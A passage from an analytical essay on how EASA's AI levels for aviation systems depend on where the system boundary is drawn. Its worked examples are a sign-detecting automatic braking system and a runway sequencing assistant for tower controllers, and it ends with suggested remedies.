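The air traffic definition causes a different problem. An AI level describes how much authority a user keeps over an AI-based system, but if the air traffic controller is part of the system, no user is left outside it. The developer therefore needs a second boundary around the equipment alone. EASA seems to assume one, since it applies its air traffic guidance to "equipment" that supports, complements or replaces users' tasks. The same document, however, cites the wider definition. European law uses both boundaries.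 Air traffic service providers must assess the safety of changes to the whole functional system, while rules adopted in 2023 cover the certification of the equipment itself. A tool's manufacturer and the service provider using it may therefore mean different things by "the system".

The order of EASA's steps does not fully settle the system boundary. The developer lists the users and their high-level tasks before determining the system, but both lists cover only people and tasks that interact with that system. A developer who thinks of the product as a camera unit may leave out the pilot, while one who has automatic braking in mind will list the pilot, with a task such as taxiing the aircraft. Developers will probably have to go through these steps more than once.

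### Three boundaries for the braking system

In Pai's example, the controller can both brake and send an alert, but Pai analyses only the alert. The levels in this table come from applying EASA's text to Pai's description and are not official classifications.

| Boundary | What the crew notices | AI level |
|---|---|---|
| Sign detector alone | Nothing directly | 1A |
| Detector and crew alert | A warning about a closed area | 1A, or 1B if the warning tells the pilot to stop |
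| Whole system with automatic braking | The aircraft brakes by itself | 2A, or 3A if the pilot cannot intervene in time |

Taken alone, the detector acquires and analyses information, which fits level 1A. Because it presents nothing to a user, a supplier might prefer the new level 0. But EASA reserves that level for AI with no link to decision-making, and the alert and the braking both depend on the detector's results. In Issue 2, EASA also tells developers to characterise the whole system instead of its learned components, so a developer probably could not use this boundary for an aircraft approval. A supplier may well still sell the detector on its own and quote a level for it.

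If the system includes the alert, its AI level can depend on how the cockpit message is worded. "No Entry sign ahead" adds to the pilot's information, while "Stop" is a proposed action that the pilot can accept or reject. A developer who is unsure should assume the higher level, 1B.

Automatic braking takes the system to at least level 2A if it counts toward the classification. It counts under one of EASA's rules but may not under another. Under the first, the developer assigns the highest level that the AI-based system reaches at its full capability, so a system that can brake is at least 2A even if an airline uses only the alert. Under the second, the developer excludes tasks allocated to "other (sub)systems not based on ML technology". The braking controller contains no model, and Pai treats it as conventional software. If braking is the controller's task, the developer can exclude it,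 and the level drops to 1A or 1B even though the aircraft still brakes when the network reports a sign.

The word "other" in "other subsystems" is ambiguous. EASA defines an AI-based system as one that contains conventional subsystems and at least one subsystem with a learned component. "Other subsystems" could therefore mean only conventional equipment with a separate function, such as a backup radio, or every conventional part, including those that act on the model's output.

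The narrower exclusion is more convincing because excluding every conventional part would let a developer bring almost any system down to level 1 by having the network report what it detects and leaving the decision to ordinary code. EASA's example of level 2A, an automatic landing that continues at decision height, would also fall to level 1 if a network found the runway and a conventional autopilot flew the aircraft. EASA's wording allows this, although EASA is very unlikely to have intended it.

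### Can the pilot oversee the braking?

Level 2A requires the pilot to be able to cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. Pai's figures make it possible to test this. At a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots stops in

15.4 / 6 ≈ 2.6 seconds.

A pilot who takes 3 seconds to react cannot release the brakes before the aircraft stops. If the network mistakes another object for a sign, the passengers will therefore go through a full emergency stop before the pilot can intervene.

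The system could give the pilot more time by sounding the alert first and braking as late as possible. At 30 knots, the aircraft has 66 metres left when the alert sounds and needs the last 20 to stop. It covers the other 46 metres in 3 seconds, so the pilot would react just as the brakes engage, with no time to look for the sign and judge whether the alert is right. At 20 knots, the pilot would have about 6 seconds.

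Gentler braking also helps, but it lengthens the stopping distance. At 2 metres per second squared, stopping from 30 knots takes 7.7 seconds, and a pilot who reacts after 3 seconds could cancel the braking while the aircraft is still moving at about 18 knots. At that rate the aircraft needs 59 metres to stop, so the brakes have to engage within half a second of the alert. Whether level 2A fits can therefore depend on the taxiing speed and braking force as well as on the system's software.

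When the network misses a sign, the system gives the pilot no decision to check. The pilot can still brake, because they were watching for signs anyway, but they are then supervising the taxiing more than they are supervising the system.

EASA's wording can be read leniently. In one passage, it requires that the user can intervene in every "decision-making and/or action implementation". A developer could argue that the pilot is in charge of taxiing throughout and need not be able to interrupt a stop that lasts under 3 seconds. A strict reader would rule out both 2A and 2B, which share this requirement, and choose 3A, where the user can override the system only in selected cases after an alert. Level 3A fits poorly, however, because the pilot is steering by hand. Choosing it would also have a large practical effect, because Issue 2 contains no guidance for level 3 and the developer would have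 to turn to Proposed Issue 03.

EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and warns that having a human in the loop is not enough. In a case of false braking at full force at 30 knots, the pilot cannot realistically perform the role that level 2A assigns.

### A sequencing assistant for air traffic controllers

In one published case from air traffic management, researchers did assign a level. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) presents a method for assessing AI in aviation while it is still being designed. The paper uses "system" to mean the AI together with the other equipment, the people, their tasks and the operating conditions.

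An assessment team using the framework first determines the AI level, the maturity of the design and the certification objectives that apply. It then describes the whole system, lists what can vary (such as a controller's reaction time or the wind), and builds scenarios in which these variations could cause trouble. Finally, it rates the design as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable in up to ten areas, including safety, security, human factors and liability. If the evidence is too weak to decide between two ratings, the team assigns both.

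Stroeve and colleagues try the framework on the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, a prototype for tower controllers at Alicante Airport in Spain, which has a single runway. A learned model predicts how many seconds remain until each arriving aircraft lands. A conventional optimisation program uses these predictions, along with taxi times, departure slots and wake turbulence categories, to calculate the order in which aircraft should use the runway. The controller's display highlights any change to the order and gives a short reason. The controller accepts the new order by following it, or rejects it by clearing a different aircraft. The controller still gives pilots all clearances by voice.

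Stroeve and colleagues rate the assistant at 2A because the controller keeps full authority and receives specific solutions, which they can reject. This reasoning would fit level 1B equally well, since EASA's example for that level is a user who accepts or amends a single suggestion. Stroeve and colleagues also compare automation scales, and there they describe a 2A system as carrying out actions under the operator's direction, but at Alicante the controller issues every clearance.

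The best argument for 2A is that if the controller does nothing, the highlighted entries on the display stop blinking after ten seconds and the new order stays in place. The assistant therefore changes the plan unless someone objects. This is an automatic action if the assistant's function is to maintain the runway sequence, but only a display update if its function is to inform the controller.

Other boundaries would give other results. If the developer excludes the optimiser because it contains no trained model, only the arrival-time predictor is left to classify, although it never suggests a sequence. The predictor alone resembles EASA's example of level 1A, a model that predicts climb rates for controllers. If the system includes the controller, as in the air traffic definition, there is no user outside the system for the AI level to refer to.

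The optimiser may not stay excluded. Waller lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that EASA now counts as AI. According to EASA, Proposed Issue 03 also extends the guidance to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. If this covers the optimiser, the assistant's level could rise without any change to its software. The braking controller is less likely to be affected if it follows a simple rule. EASA said in Issue 2 that it was not targeting rule-based algorithms it had already certified, and that it would define a boundary for each technique.

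Using the wide boundary, Stroeve and colleagues find problems that a test of the predictor would miss. In one scenario, the model overestimates the time until an aircraft lands, so the assistant moves a departure ahead of it. Something near the runway distracts the controller, who does not notice the change. After some confusion, the controller clears the departure late, in the order shown on the display, and the arriving crew has to break off the landing. The prediction error might have been harmless if the controller had noticed the change or acted promptly.

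The later version of the prototype was rated at least tolerable for safety, but responsibility and liability might still be unacceptable. Nobody had defined the developers' responsibility for the tool, and the controller could be liable after following a bad suggestion. These ratings are illustrative and still uncertain, but they are relevant to the AI level because level 2A assigns full authority to a controller who may not notice that the sequence is wrong.

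The developers did not choose their objectives by level alone. They required the assistant to recognise when a controller's changes produce a poor sequence and to suggest a better one, which EASA expects only from level 2B.

The assistant is one of six use cases in HAIKU, a European research project. Stroeve and colleagues list another, which helps pilots find an alternative airport, as "2A/2B", a combined level that does not exist in EASA's scheme. The label may just reflect an early design, but the two levels have different objectives, so the developers would have to choose one before approval.

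### One model, several functions

In the braking system, one confirmed detection can lead to an alert or to braking. Suppose the manufacturer also sends the detections to a log that airports use to find faded signs. If the three functions are classified separately, the log might be level 0, the alert 1A or 1B, and the braking 2A. If they form one system, the highest level applies to all of it, including the log. If three companies build the three functions around the same camera unit, each can draw its own boundary, and the same network ends up in systems with three different levels.

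The network's developer can deal with this by meeting the objectives for the most demanding use, but only if it knows about every use. An airline might buy the alert first and have the braking connected two years later. The level would rise even though nobody had changed the network, and the developer might then need evidence it never collected.

Separate boundaries can also lead to a wrong probability. An analyst who treats the alert and the braking as two systems, each of which fails to respond to 2 in 10,000 signs, might calculate the chance that both fail as

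0.0002 × 0.0002 = 4 in 100 million.

But both functions depend on the same confirmation, so one missed sign disables both. The correct figure is still 2 in 10,000, which is 5,000 times higher. The mistake is much easier to avoid if a single analysis covers both functions.

### How the boundary changes the safety target

The numerical requirement for the learned component depends on where its boundary is drawn within the system. Pai includes the confirmation step in the component, so the component may fail to confirm at most 2 in 10,000 of the signs it encounters. If the confirmation step belongs to the braking controller, as in the study from which Pai took the example, the component is only the detector. With Pai's threshold of six detections in twelve images, its target becomes a miss rate of 0.1 per image. The two figures differ by a factor of 500, but both are requirements for the same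 design, one measured per sign and the other per image.

A supplier who meets one target may still fail the other. The supplier has to test complete encounters if the confirmation step is inside the system boundary, but can measure recall on single images if it is outside. The network that fails completely in strong glare passes the single-image test but fails the encounter test. If one company supplies the detector and another the confirmation software, both can meet their specifications while the crew gets no alert in 1 encounter in 100. The aircraft manufacturer will discover this only by testing the two together, with enough glare in the test.

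When the confirmation step is outside the system boundary, the detector's target also depends on a setting that someone else controls. With a threshold of six detections, the detector's miss rate can be up to 0.124. If the controller's developer raises the threshold to seven to reduce false alarms, the limit falls to 0.083. A detector with a miss rate of 0.10 would then no longer meet the target, even though its supplier had not changed it.

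The boundary can affect whether EASA accepts a design. EASA currently bans items at development assurance level A or B anywhere inside the learned component, but critical functions may need a conventional monitor at level A. If the developer counts the monitor as post-processing, it falls inside the component, and the ban, read literally, rules out the design. The same design can qualify if the monitor is a separate subsystem. EASA may not have meant to discourage a well-developed monitor, since its caution is about learned components, but developers have good reason to place the monitor outside.

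### Is the high-level task a good basis?

EASA has good reasons to start from the high-level task. The AI level is meant to describe what people hand over to a machine, and a pilot hands over braking regardless of which piece of software contains the model. Starting from the task also avoids inflating the level by classifying small internal functions.

Developers can also identify the task before they have chosen an architecture. The HAIKU project rated a coordinator for drone and air taxi traffic at level 3A when it contained no AI and the researchers were only simulating its behaviour. EASA says the levels are meant to be a generic and consistent reference for all aviation domains. A scale tied to one kind of architecture would not do this well, especially as EASA wants the framework in NPA 2025-07, its 2025 proposal on AI trustworthiness, to allow AI in further domains later.

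Even if the AI level is wrong, the functional hazard assessment still has to cover an unwanted automatic emergency stop, and the severity of that hazard determines the safety objective and the assurance level.

Developers can describe the task in different ways, which weakens this approach. EASA wants the task described at the highest level of interaction between the person and the system. If the task is to taxi the aircraft, the pilot does nearly all of it and the braking system only helps, but if the task is to stop before a closed area, the system can do all of it. Both descriptions are accurate, and a developer has a commercial reason to prefer the one that leads to less work.

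Under-classification is the more serious risk because an under-classified system can enter service without anyone having shown that the crew can oversee it. An over-classified system requires extra work from its developer or may never reach the market. EASA's rule to assume the higher level in case of doubt offers limited protection, because a developer who has found a description of the task that fits the lower level may not be in doubt.

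Published objections to the scheme have mostly concerned how much authority AI should have, rather than where a system ends. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) focused on authority in its comments to Halldale, and *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), its joint position paper with the international federation of pilots' associations, calls for humans to retain full control and accountability in all operations. Such objections bear on the boundary when the pilot has authority under the assigned level but no time to use it.

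The evidence that classification is open to argument comes mainly from EASA's wording and from cases such as the sequencing assistant. More direct criticism may appear when EASA publishes its responses to the comments on NPA 2025-07.

On balance, the high-level task is a better basis for the AI level than the division of the software, as long as the developer also counts the conventional parts that act on the model's output.

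### Possible remedies

Developers could settle the concept of operations before they draw the system boundary. EASA already requires this document, which describes the users, operating conditions, division of tasks and scenarios, including those in which the AI performs badly. But in EASA's process, the developer writes it after determining the system. If the order were reversed, the developer of the braking system would first set out who brakes, when, and how the pilot can object. The system would then include everything needed to make that work, from the camera to the brake command.

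EASA also suggests that authorities ask applicants about the intended function and the human role before discussing detailed approval routes. The developer would still choose how to describe the task, but the authority would see that choice while it was easy to change.

EASA could also clarify which conventional parts a developer may leave outside the system boundary. One possible test is whether the part would work the same way without the model's output. Under this test, a developer could leave out a backup radio but would have to include the braking controller and the sequence optimiser, because both depend on that output. The test might include too much, such as a flight planning program that uses one learned wind forecast among dozens of other inputs.

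Under EASA's approach to AI-based tools, a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output unchecked. A developer might draw the system boundary in the same way, leaving out a conventional subsystem that independently checks the model's output and including one that simply acts on it.

It would take less work to record the boundary together with the level. A reader learns very little about the braking system from "Level 2A" alone. A more useful entry would read: "Level 2A, from the camera to the brake command, including the confirmation step and the controller; user: the taxiing pilot; maximum speed 20 knots; about 6 seconds between alert and braking." The entry could also give the level of each function and list everything else that uses the model's output. If someone later connected another function or raised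 the maximum speed, the developer would have to reconsider the level. Such a record cannot prevent a poor classification, but an authority could use its details to challenge one.

Developers can also test whether the user has the authority that the level assigns. Stroeve and colleagues propose giving controllers wrong sequences in a simulator and measuring how often they notice. A developer could test pilots the same way with false braking. If pilots intervened in time in all of 59 independent trials, the developer would have 95% confidence that they can do so in at least 95% of cases. Repeated trials with the same few pilots would be weaker evidence, because pilots soon learn to expect the false braking. At 30 knots and full braking force, a pilot with Pai's reaction time would fail the first trial, and the developer would have to change either the design or the claimed level.
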